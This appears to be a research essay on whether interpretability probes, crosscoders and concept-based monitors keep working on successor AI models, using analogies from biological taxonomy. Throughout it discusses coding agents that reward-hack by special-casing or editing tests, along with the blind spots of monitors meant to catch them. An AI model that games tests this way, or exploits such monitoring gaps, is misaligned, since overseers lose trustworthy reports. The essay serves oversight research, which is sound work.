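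Rieppel's objection has some force in interpretability. A researcher can match thousands of latents automatically and find that the matches fit together well, but they would fit just as well if both autoencoders had an "animal" latent that misses dogs. Steering and ablation can provide the causal grounding that Rieppel asks for.

### Probes and dictionaries after fine-tuning

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a concept carries over from a base model to models trained from it. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text from its R1 model. The 450 prompts were hard to classify by vocabulary because safe and unsafe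 ones used the same alarming words. For example, one asked how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person.

In the successor models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

Some geometry explains why such a large rotation does so little damage. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their averages d′ standard deviations apart. Then

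AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the successor's classes differ only in having rotated by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. At 35 degrees that is 82 per cent, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.89. On the distilled models the probes did better than this, keeping 88 to 98 per cent, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so distillation had not singled out safety.

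A probe's AUC can stay stable after fine-tuning while its false alarm rate changes, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. With the threshold left at its default, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models. Even when a concept carries over to a fine-tuned model, the alarm built on it may need a new threshold.

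Inheritance also occurs during a model's initial training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early versions of a model to predict whether it would answer test questions correctly. A probe from step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final version. The paper attributes this to an "invariant property" of the architecture, but later versions in a training run also inherit their weights from earlier ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the probe on a model with the same architecture but different random starting weights.

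Autoencoders trained on one model work less consistently on another. In a 2024 experiment summarised by Tsatsos, Kissane's team replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the base model. The chat model kept 98.85 per cent of its predictive performance, compared with 99.01 per cent using an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The same approach reconstructed activations poorly for an early Gemma model. In 2026, Galichin's team found that base-model autoencoders reconstructed chat models' activations 7 to 8 per cent worse across three model families, and that latents often activated in different patterns.

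Those changed patterns matter more to an overseer than the modest loss of accuracy. In the successor, a latent labelled "legal clauses" could begin to respond to formal language in general and still help to rebuild the model's activations. Its label would then be wrong, but the error would not show up in the reconstruction score.

### Looking for concepts that only the successor has

A reused probe cannot reveal a concept that appeared during fine-tuning. For that purpose researchers use crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. A crosscoder computes one set of latent values f₁, f₂, … for each input and rebuilds both models' activations from it, using a separate decoder direction for each model:

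x̂_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat

The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the latent. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the measure as

Rⱼ = ‖dⱼ_base‖ / (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared concept, a value near 1 suggests one found only in the base model, and a value near 0 suggests one that is new in the successor.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original method of training crosscoders can make an old concept look new. It uses an L1 penalty equal to each latent's value, f, multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, one for each model. If both models represent refusal with a direction of length 1, the crosscoder can use a single latent with lengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2f. It can also use two latents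 that are active on the same inputs, one with lengths of 1 and 0 and the other with 0 and 1. Their penalties also add up to 2f, so the L1 term does not favor the shared latent. If training produces the two separate latents, a reader would see one concept vanish and another appear, although both models represent refusal the same way.

The penalty can also shrink a direction to zero in the model that uses it less. When Minder and colleagues used an L1 crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that appeared to be only in the chat model were also present in the base model.

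Limiting the number of active latents, instead of penalising their size, largely solved this problem. Splitting a concept uses two of the allowed latents instead of one, so training favours a single shared latent. Most of the remaining chat-only latents were genuine, and several were easy to understand. One responded when a user stated something false, and others responded to different reasons for refusing a request.

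Minder and colleagues then tested whether these latents affected behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the later layers of the chat model. The half ranked most specific to the chat model removed 50 per cent of the difference in predictions over the first nine words or word fragments analysed, while the other half removed 6 per cent. Over whole responses, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part it captured.

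Crosscoders also have a bias in the other direction, toward shared concepts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that a latent that reduces errors in both models helps the training objective more than one that reduces errors in only one, so a crosscoder may miss rare new concepts. Minder and colleagues also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations. This distinction matters to an overseer because a new concept needs new examples, while old examples may still be useful for a concept that has shifted.

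### Separately trained models

Two models trained from different random starting points share no weights. Neuron 500 in one has no particular relation to neuron 500 in the other, and a direction copied between them is meaningless until someone translates it. This may be why directions for detecting deliberately backdoored models worked across models with the same base but not across models with different bases in a 2024 Anthropic study that Tsatsos cites.

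Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, supply the translation. They run 600 neutral sentences through both models and record the activations aᵢ in one and bᵢ in the other. They then find the matrix R that minimises

Σ‖R(aᵢ − ā) − (bᵢ − b̄)‖²

where ā and b̄ are the averages. R may rotate the activations but not stretch them. A probe with direction w in the old model becomes Rw in the new one, and the procedure needs no labels. The table gives results for difference-in-means probes moved between four Qwen and Gemma models.

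| What the probe detects | Trained on the new model (AUC) | Carried over (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difficulty of a mathematics problem | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Truth of a statement | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model will give in to a user's opinion | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The first three results held up well when Alpman and Altun added models from the Llama and OLMo families. For sycophancy (bottom row), logistic regression, another common type of probe, did much worse after transfer, falling from 0.82 to 0.62.

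Convergence is a plausible explanation for this pattern. Whether a request is unsafe is a property of the text, and models trained on similar text are under similar pressure to represent it. Sycophancy is a property of the model's own conduct, and these models often gave in on different questions. Their agreement on when to give in was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement accounted for nearly all of the difference-in-means probe's loss on prompts where the user's opinion contradicted the model's original answer, but across all the prompts, most of the loss came from the direction itself. Behaviour is what safety monitors most need to detect, but this test used only 32 claims, so it is weak evidence about behaviour in general.

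The same experiments show a limit of congruence as a test. Maps more flexible than a rotation matched the two models' activations on the neutral sentences more closely, but probes transferred through them worked less well. With 20,000 sentences, about 97 per cent of the variation lay in a quarter of the directions, and the flexible maps reduced error by shrinking the other directions. Those other directions held about 40 per cent of the mathematics probe's weight. Two models can therefore appear closely aligned on ordinary text even when the map between them distorts the concept an overseer wants to monitor.

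Ognev and colleagues looked for shared concepts without choosing them in advance. They trained one dictionary for four separately trained models of about a billion parameters each, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in activations as four separate autoencoders did. Of the 128 latents most active in each model on the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

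Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the models for rebuilding one another's activations from the same latents. The labels are better evidence because training did not use them. A label that described a latent clearly in one model usually did so in the others, with correlations above 0.9. However, only about a tenth of the shared labels met a strict standard of clarity when tested on each model. Scores for the latents' functional roles agreed less, with average correlations of 0.52 on the input side and 0.48 on the output side. So a latent may mark the same topic in two models but contribute to different behaviour.

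Matching separate autoencoders after training finds less overlap, but this probably understates what the models share. Paulo and Belrose found large disagreements even between autoencoders trained on the same model, so some failed matches are due to the autoencoders rather than the models.

### Whether a monitor needs common ancestry

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether to classify parts of organisms by what they do. On one widely accepted view, a heart is an organ whose selected function is to pump blood. Griffiths argues instead that anatomy and related sciences identify parts by homology.

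For an alarm, it is natural to match concepts by function. An overseer wants the alarm to sound when the model cheats, whether the model inherited its representation of cheating or developed one independently. Probes that do the same job need not even point in the same direction. Alpman and Altun's transferred probe for mathematical difficulty was almost at right angles to the one trained on the new model, with a cosine of 0.13, yet it kept about 95 per cent of that probe's advantage over chance.

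Ancestry matters more for cases that nobody has tested. Bats fly like birds but have no feathers. Similarly, an independently learned concept may resemble the original only where similar data and training objectives made them alike, while an inherited concept may resemble it even on rare inputs. That would be a reason to test a probe more widely before using it on a separately trained model. But this is an inference from biology, and none of these experiments tests both kinds of concept on the same rare behaviour. Inherited concepts may not stay the same either, since chat training changed how well probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies in Llama.

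A model's name does not show whether developers built it from the previous version's weights or trained it from scratch, and outsiders may not know. A distilled model can also inherit from more than one model. DeepSeek's smaller models, for example, got their weights from Qwen or Llama and learned their style of reasoning from R1.

A developer who still has the labelled examples for a predefined concept can train a new probe instead of moving the old one, as Alpman and Altun recommend. In their four main tests, a moved probe did no better than one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model. For conduct such as sycophancy, the developer must also label the new model's own behaviour. A discovered concept has only its unit, its label and the passages that activate it, so anyone who wants to find it in another model has to establish a match.

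Labelled runs from the successor can also settle whether the coding agent really cheats less. If a probe catches a share t of cheating runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, and it flags a share q of all runs, the true rate of cheating is

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the probe flagged 90 per cent of cheating runs and 1 per cent of honest runs in the old model. A flag rate of 4 per cent would then mean that about 3.4 per cent of runs involved cheating. If the probe flagged only 45 per cent of cheating runs and 0.5 per cent of honest runs in the successor, the flag rate would halve to 2 per cent even if the successor cheated just as often.

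## How can fixed and discovered categories be combined and revised?

Hennig's reciprocal illumination is one way to revise categories. Biologists use a provisional group to decide which traits to examine more closely, and can then use those traits to correct the group. Hennig, as quoted by Sterner, described this as a method of "checking, correcting, and rechecking".

The classification of whales shows how fixed and discovered categories can be combined and revised. Palaeontologists once linked whales to an extinct group of hoofed meat-eaters because they had similar teeth. In the 1990s, DNA comparisons placed whales among the even-toed hoofed mammals, close to hippos. Those mammals have a distinctive ankle bone with a pulley shape at each end, so palaeontologists had a reason to examine the ankles of early whales, which still had legs. In 2001, two teams described fossil whales with that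 bone. Most biologists now think the similar teeth evolved independently.

Hennig answered the charge of circularity, which Sokal and Sneath pressed, with a reply borrowed from the ethnographer Mühlmann, that it "applies logically, but not to practical investigation". That reply is rather weak. A better one is that each round can overturn the guess that started it, as happened with the whales' teeth, whereas a circular argument always concludes what it assumed.

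But the rounds of revision could also settle on groups that are consistent with each other but wrong. The best protection is evidence that doesn't depend on the provisional groups. Hennig used where organisms live as one such check, and DNA provided another for whales. An essay on taxonomy in Inference similarly recommends combining as many sources of evidence as possible, and treats each species as a hypothesis to test.

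### An independent check for monitors

This loop can easily go wrong if reviewers read only the runs that the monitor flags. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 1,000 runs and the monitor flags 600 of them. Those 600 become the team's examples of cheating. The monitor will then score 100 per cent on a test made from them, although it misses 40 per cent of the cheating. Retraining on the same examples may increase the monitor's confidence without making it better at finding the other 400.

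Hidden tests can provide a check on the monitor's categories because their results don't depend on what the monitor reported. Reviewers should also label a random sample of runs before they see the monitor's scores, since a high score for reward hacking may lead them to find it where there is none. Researchers can use steering and ablation to test separately whether the unit behind the score affects the agent's behaviour.

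No single check is enough. An agent may pass hidden tests with a solution it copied against instructions, and reviewers may miss a trick they have never seen before. But these checks fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between the monitor and people who have read its output.

### Names that survive a revision

Revising categories causes trouble for people who rely on the old names, such as doctors, farmers and customs officers. Biologists reduce this trouble by keeping the rules for naming groups separate from debates about how to group organisms.

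A taxonomist who names a new species must designate a type specimen, usually a preserved individual in a museum or herbarium. The type fixes which species the name refers to. It doesn't have to be typical of the species, and it doesn't determine the species' boundaries. If taxonomists later split the species, the original name stays with the part that includes the type.

That is why *Anopheles maculipennis*, once the name for a group of mosquito species, is still the name of one of them. Entomologists add "sensu stricto" when they mean that species alone and "sensu lato" when they mean the whole group. Without either term, a reader can't tell whether an old malaria report is about the species or the group.

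When taxonomists merge two groups, they normally keep the older name, a rule called priority. Othniel Marsh named the dinosaur *Apatosaurus* in 1877 and *Brontosaurus* in 1879. In 1903 Elmer Riggs concluded that they were the same genus, so *Apatosaurus* became the correct name and *Brontosaurus* joined its list of synonyms. A 2015 study separated them again. Because the synonym list had kept the old name and its type, the researchers could bring *Brontosaurus* back. As an exception to priority, zoologists can keep a familiar name after discovering an older one if nobody has used the older one as valid since 1899 and the familiar one is in wide recent use.

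Even with types and synonym lists, a name can be ambiguous, because two experts can use the same name, with the same type, for groups of different sizes. Carefully maintained databases therefore record whose definition of a name they use, often with the abbreviation "sec.", from the Latin for "according to".

### Birds, reptiles and the PhyloCode

The reclassification of birds shows why such records matter. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so a group that contains crocodiles and lizards but not birds omits some descendants of its common ancestor. Cladists don't accept such groups, so they either include birds among the reptiles or stop using "reptile" as a formal category.

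Ernst Mayr wanted to keep the traditional arrangement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted the ancestry of birds but thought that their shared adaptations justified a separate group of equal rank. Crocodiles would stay with the reptiles because they have kept the reptiles' general build and way of life. Both sides agreed on the facts about crocodiles but disagreed about what a classification should record.

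Whether birds count as reptiles has a large effect on simple statistics. There are roughly 12,000 living species of reptile in the traditional sense and 11,000 species of bird, so including birds nearly doubles the number of reptile species. Anyone who compared an old count with a new one without checking the definition would mistake the change in definition for a real increase in species.

One option is to rely less on the categories. Joseph Felsenstein, who developed statistical methods for estimating evolutionary trees, argues that disputes over classification matter less now because biologists draw their inferences directly from the trees. Incident investigators could similarly reason from the results of a causal test and ignore the category's name. A company that has promised to stop a run whenever "reward hacking" exceeds a threshold can't do that, because its promise is defined by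 that category.

The PhyloCode, a set of naming rules that took effect in 2020, doesn't require ranks and defines names by ancestry so that they follow the evolutionary tree. Under the traditional rules, a family name depends on a type and a rank, so moving the group to another rank can change its name even if its membership stays the same. One definition by ancestry makes Reptilia the smallest group that contains living turtles, lizards and crocodiles and all descendants of their common ancestor, so birds count as reptiles.

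The group's membership can change even if the wording of this definition never does. If new evidence showed that turtles had branched off before mammals separated from lizards and crocodiles, Reptilia would include human beings under the same definition. Critics of the PhyloCode worry about such shifts and about the burden of running two sets of rules side by side. Its supporters can answer that traditional names shift too, often because one specialist prefers a different rank. The encyclopedia describes the PhyloCode's adoption as still under debate.

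The designer of a monitor faces the same trade-off when a new model behaves differently. They can keep the definition of "reward hacking" fixed, which can change which runs it covers, or keep the covered runs as similar as possible, which may require changing the definition. Either can be reasonable, but readers can't tell which one the designer chose if a report says only "reward hacking".

### Leaving room for what the list omits

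Revision also takes less work if the system can use information outside its list of concepts from the start. Concept bottleneck models, which predict from human-defined concepts, do badly when the list leaves out something the task requires. Designers can add a residual, an extra channel for whatever the listed concepts don't cover.

The residual can make the listed concepts less trustworthy, however. Suppose a bottleneck model wrongly reports that an agent copied expected outputs, and an engineer corrects the concept to "absent". If the residual also contains information about copying, the final verdict may hardly move. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by modelling the concepts and the residual as jointly Gaussian. With one concept c and one residual value r, setting the concept to c′ changes the expected residual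 to

E[r | c′] = μᵣ + (cov(r, c) / var(c)) · (c′ − μ_c)

where μᵣ and μ_c are the averages. If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1, lowering the concept by 2 lowers the expected residual by 1.2. The correction therefore reaches the part of the residual that varies with the concept. On several benchmarks with incomplete lists, this design predicted better than competing ones, and corrections still worked.

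A spare channel doesn't guarantee that a model can use concepts missing from the list. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several designs on images of synthetic robots, using a set of concepts that left out foot shape. One design, called CEM, encoded the foot shape of unfamiliar robots, but in a form that a model trained on familiar ones couldn't read. Unreliable corrections also made CEM less accurate. It was right 85.8 per cent of the time without corrections. Perfect correction of up to one uncertain concept per robot raised that to 88.0 per cent, but a language model's corrections lowered it to 83.2 per cent.

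Other designs discover all their concepts from the model. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) decomposed an image model's activations into concepts and let a classifier use only the most relevant ones for each image. On ImageNet, the classifier used an average of 42 of 3,000 concepts per image, compared with about 4,238 for a rival method whose concepts were written by a language model. It was also mostly more accurate. To check what the concepts meant, the team removed a saw blade from a photograph, and the matching concept's score fell from about 0.5 to 0.25.

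*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) adds discovered concepts one at a time. Each round compares the current bottleneck with an unrestricted "teacher" model and adds the concept that best explains the bottleneck's failures where the two disagree. On six image and two text datasets, this produced smaller vocabularies than other methods that need no concept annotations, with accuracy close to the teacher's. Revision can also use other kinds of feedback. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026) mentions ESCHER, a system that improves a library of visual concepts using its past performance and feedback from models that process both images and text.

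It would also be sensible for a monitor to add whichever concept explains its current failures, but its developers would first have to know what those failures are. AnyBottle identifies them using its teacher, which learned the task from examples. A team that already had a good teacher for detecting unforeseen sabotage would have much less need for new concepts.

A sparse autoencoder can also combine fixed and discovered concepts. *AlignSAE* (2025) gives each named concept its own supervised latent and leaves another 10,000 or 100,000 latents to learn whatever else helps reconstruct the activations. It was built on GPT-2, and its named concepts are relations in factual questions. The supervised latents are assigned probabilities that sum to one, which suits questions that ask for exactly one relation. A monitor would need to score each concept separately, because a run can involve two kinds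 of misconduct or none.

### A language model with both kinds of concept

The largest mixed design so far is a language model built this way from the beginning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Just before it chooses a token, the model splits its activations into three parts:

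**h** = **k** + **u** + **r**

Here **k** is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, **u** is a weighted sum of directions for discovered ones, and **r** is the residual. The model's last step is linear, so its score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from **k**, **u** and **r**.

The team built a library of about 33,000 known concepts by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merging them. It then trained a classifier to label the training text with concepts for content, tone, demographics and alignment. The roughly 100,000 discovered concepts have no labels. Training rewards them for reproducing whatever the known concepts leave out, and penalises overlap between the two sets.

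Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each discovered concept based on the tokens it promotes most. The discovered concepts include British spelling, "you" in six languages, and typing errors. Known concepts typically scored 0.35 to 0.45 on the company's measure of coherence, and discovered ones 0.20 to 0.30. The difference is modest, but these scores describe groups of tokens, and it is harder to determine whether a concept tracks what an agent is doing.

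Keeping the two sets apart proved difficult. Their overlap stayed low for most of the initial training, then rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two changes in the training schedule, which gave the model less of the input text and made it rely more on its own predicted concepts and less on the correct labels. A further round of training with a revised penalty cut the measure of overlap by 19 per cent. Overlap matters for oversight because information about a known concept could move into the discovered set, making the reading for the known concept too low.

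The team reports that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the model's predictions and the residual for the rest. This figure uses absolute sizes:

(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

Suppose the three parts contribute 3, −2 and 1 to a token's score, with the 1 coming from the residual. The measure gives 5/6, or 83 per cent, but the total score is 2, so the residual contributes half of it. A high average therefore doesn't rule out individual decisions that depend heavily on the unexplained part. Removing the residual would have made the figure 100 per cent by construction, but it harmed the model's abilities too much.

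Another weakness was that rarer concepts often failed to respond to steering after the initial training, and about a third never activated however strongly the team pushed them. On a scale from 0 to 2, training the model to respond to steering raised the average presence of the chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality of the text from 0.97 to 1.06. Misconduct is rare in ordinary text, so it is worth testing any alarm built this way for the same weakness.

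The design also requires a developer to train the model around its vocabulary. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, which is respectable for the computing power used to train it. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much, scored from 48.2 to 67.3 per cent. But the interpretability measures cover labelled text, overlap, attribution and steering, and a model could do well on all of them even if its vocabulary missed a planted case of sabotage.

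### Finding a concept by its relations

Sometimes people know how a concept should behave but can't label examples of it. Hänni, writing for a research team, proposed listing the relations that a concept must satisfy and searching the model's activations for something that satisfies them. Researchers would then fix the relations in advance and discover where the concept is in the activations.

Truth is the main example. If a statement is true, its negation is false. A 2022 method by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt uses this to look for a direction that gives each statement a score a and its negation a score b, both between 0 and 1, with a low value of

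(a − (1 − b))² + min(a, b)²

The left-hand term is small when the scores add up to one, and the right-hand term is small when at least one score is close to zero. The right-hand term stops the search from giving every statement a score of one half. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25. Without using any labels for truth, the method found a direction that matched the truth fairly well.

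However, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". It also can't rule out other properties that reverse under negation, such as what a character in the text believes. Hänni points out a similar problem with searching for a model's preferences. The relations that rational preferences satisfy also hold for the expected value of any quantity, so the search could return a quantity that the model represents but that doesn't reflect its preferences.

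Hänni suggested also searching for probabilities, plans and quantities conserved in physics, but the team had not yet run most of these experiments. A monitor for lies could flag statements that the model asserts but represents as false. This would avoid training on a template for lying, but every mistake in finding how the model represents truth would carry over to the monitor.

### Concepts that do not belong to the task

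Anomalous concept detection compares the concepts active in a run with those the task should need. An agent booking a holiday has obvious uses for concepts of flights and passports but not for viruses or its own off-switch. An overseer could flag either of the latter without having listed it as dangerous beforehand.

The overseer could score each active concept by how surprising it is in a given kind of task, using −log₂ p, where p is the share of past runs of that kind in which the concept was active. A concept active in one run out of eight scores 3, and one active in one run out of 8,192 scores 13. The overseer could then send only the most surprising concepts to a reviewer, who would still need to know what those concepts mean.

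This method would probably miss the coding agent that special-cases its tests, because test files, expected outputs and branches are all normal in programming and only their combination is suspicious. Frequent misconduct would cause a more basic problem. A detector trained on runs like Goodfire's, at least half of which involved hacking, would learn to treat cheating as normal. Innocent work can also look unusual. For example, an agent that screens orders for dangerous pathogens would have good reason to represent viruses.

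The nearest published test is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The researchers built detectors to flag inputs whose internal features differed substantially from those in a trusted set, and tested them on models trained to behave differently in particular contexts. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. The researchers concluded that such methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve for high-stakes ones. Because the detectors measured statistical differences rather than whether a concept belonged to the task, the holiday-booking version of the idea remains largely untested.

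### From a recurring latent to an alarm

Discovered units that are repeatedly active during incidents can become predefined concepts. Suppose a developer has 40 runs in which a coding agent passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. An unnamed latent, number 8,412, is active in 24 of them and in only 1 per cent of ordinary coding runs.

The developer has searched 16,384 latents for a pattern, so it first has to consider whether the match is due to chance. If every latent were active in 1 per cent of runs and had nothing to do with cheating, about 11 would still be active in at least four of the 40 incidents. Four appearances could therefore easily be a coincidence, but 24 would be almost impossible by chance. The latent might still track something incidental, such as a programming language that is common in the incidents, so the comparison runs should involve similar tasks.

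The developer then tests whether latent 8,412 contributes to cheating by rerunning the same tasks with it switched off, and again with other latents of similar strength switched off instead. If cheating falls only when latent 8,412 is off, the latent probably contributes to it. But the latent might represent an earlier cause, such as a judgement that the task is impossible. In that case "impossible task" would be a better name than "cheating", and the right response might be to fix the task.

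Suppose the evidence favours special-casing. The developer writes a definition, such as "returns expected test outputs without computing them", and asks reviewers to apply it to new runs without seeing the latent. Their disagreements will show where the wording is weak. For example, a function that returns the number of days in each month can properly contain a table of answers, so the definition should exclude tables that the task calls for. Reviewers record each such decision next to the definition.

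The developer then builds a labelled test set, perhaps 300 runs with special-casing and 3,000 without. Many of the positive examples must come from hidden-test failures and random samples, including runs in which the latent did not activate. If the developer used the latent to find all the examples, the new category would miss the same cases the latent misses. The developer trains a probe on separate examples. If the latent catches 60 per cent of the positive test runs and the probe catches 85 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, the developer has a good reason to use the probe. With 300 positive runs, the margin of error on that 85 per cent is about four percentage points.

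Finally, the developer adds "special-casing tests" to the fixed list. The entry should give the definition, its date and author, the test set, the threshold, and the models on which the probe has passed. It should also keep "latent 8,412" as a former name, along with the name of the autoencoder it came from, so that an investigator can connect old incident reports to the new alarm. If the probe later fails on a new model, the developer can still use the definition and test set to determine what a replacement has to detect.

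### Old statistics after a split

Adding a narrower alarm often means splitting an existing one. Suppose a developer replaces a monitor's single "reward hacking" alarm with two, one for special-casing tests and one for editing test files. For a month, the developer uses all three alarms on the same 10,000 runs.

| | Special-casing only | Test editing only | Both new alarms | Neither new alarm | Total |
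|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old alarm fired | 210 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| Old alarm silent | 50 | 10 | 0 | 9,540 | 9,600 |

The new alarms fire 320 times for special-casing and 160 times for test editing. Someone who added these figures would report 480 cases of reward hacking, a 20 per cent rise from 400. But 60 runs set off both alarms, so the alarms flagged only 420 different runs. The agent hasn't changed either, since all the figures describe the same month.

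The table also lets the developer estimate older figures. Suppose the old alarm fired on 300 of 10,000 runs in an earlier month. In the overlap month, special-casing accounted for 270 of the 400 old alarms and for 50 of the 9,600 runs on which the old alarm was silent. The estimate for the earlier month is

300 × 270/400 + 9,700 × 50/9,600 ≈ 253

This assumes that the agent cheated in the same mix of ways in both months. If the developer has kept the old activations, it can run the new probes on them and avoid the assumption. Otherwise a chart should show a break at the date of the split and mark the earlier figures as estimates.

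The developer should read the 40 runs that only the old alarm flagged before switching it off. They may be false alarms, or they may involve a kind of cheating that neither new category covers. Dropping them unread could leave the monitor unable to detect that cheating, even if the figures look neater.

The biological rule for names would work badly here. When a species is split, its name stays with the part that includes the type specimen. If "reward hacking" also stayed with only one part, its rate might suddenly fall from 400 to 160. It would be clearer to keep "reward hacking" for any run that belongs to either part, as biologists do with "sensu lato" ("in the broad sense"), and give each part a new name. The broader name also needs a version number, because it covers 420 runs, while the old alarm covered 400.

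### What a frozen test set can anchor

A frozen test set can fix what an alarm's name refers to, much as a type specimen does for a species name. When two teams disagree about what "special-casing tests" means, they can go back to the same labelled runs. Unlike a type specimen, the test set also includes examples that fall outside the category and lets people measure errors. But the test runs may be in a new model's training data, in which case its activations on them could differ from those in real work.

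The larger difference is that a developer may replace a model within months, while a species usually stays much the same for far longer than the career of the taxonomist who named it. A new model might stop copying expected outputs and instead write code that works only for the narrow range of inputs that the tests use. The probe could still catch 90 per cent of the frozen examples while missing most of the new behaviour, so its stable score would not show that the harm was growing.

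Developers therefore need a second test set, which they update with recent incidents, hidden-test failures and runs from the current model. Suppose a probe's catch rate stays at 90 per cent on the frozen set but falls from 88 to 55 per cent on the recent one. The probe still detects what it used to detect, so the fall on the recent set shows that the category or the probe is out of date. A company that reported only the recent set could not tell whether the probe had got worse or the examples had got harder.

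Taxonomists can debate a revision for decades, as they did over birds, but overseers may have to add an alarm within days of an incident, before they have a settled definition or a large test set. They can mark the alarm as provisional and set a date for review. The old alarm should keep running until its replacement has caught at least as much on both test sets, even if the old alarm's name is already obsolete.
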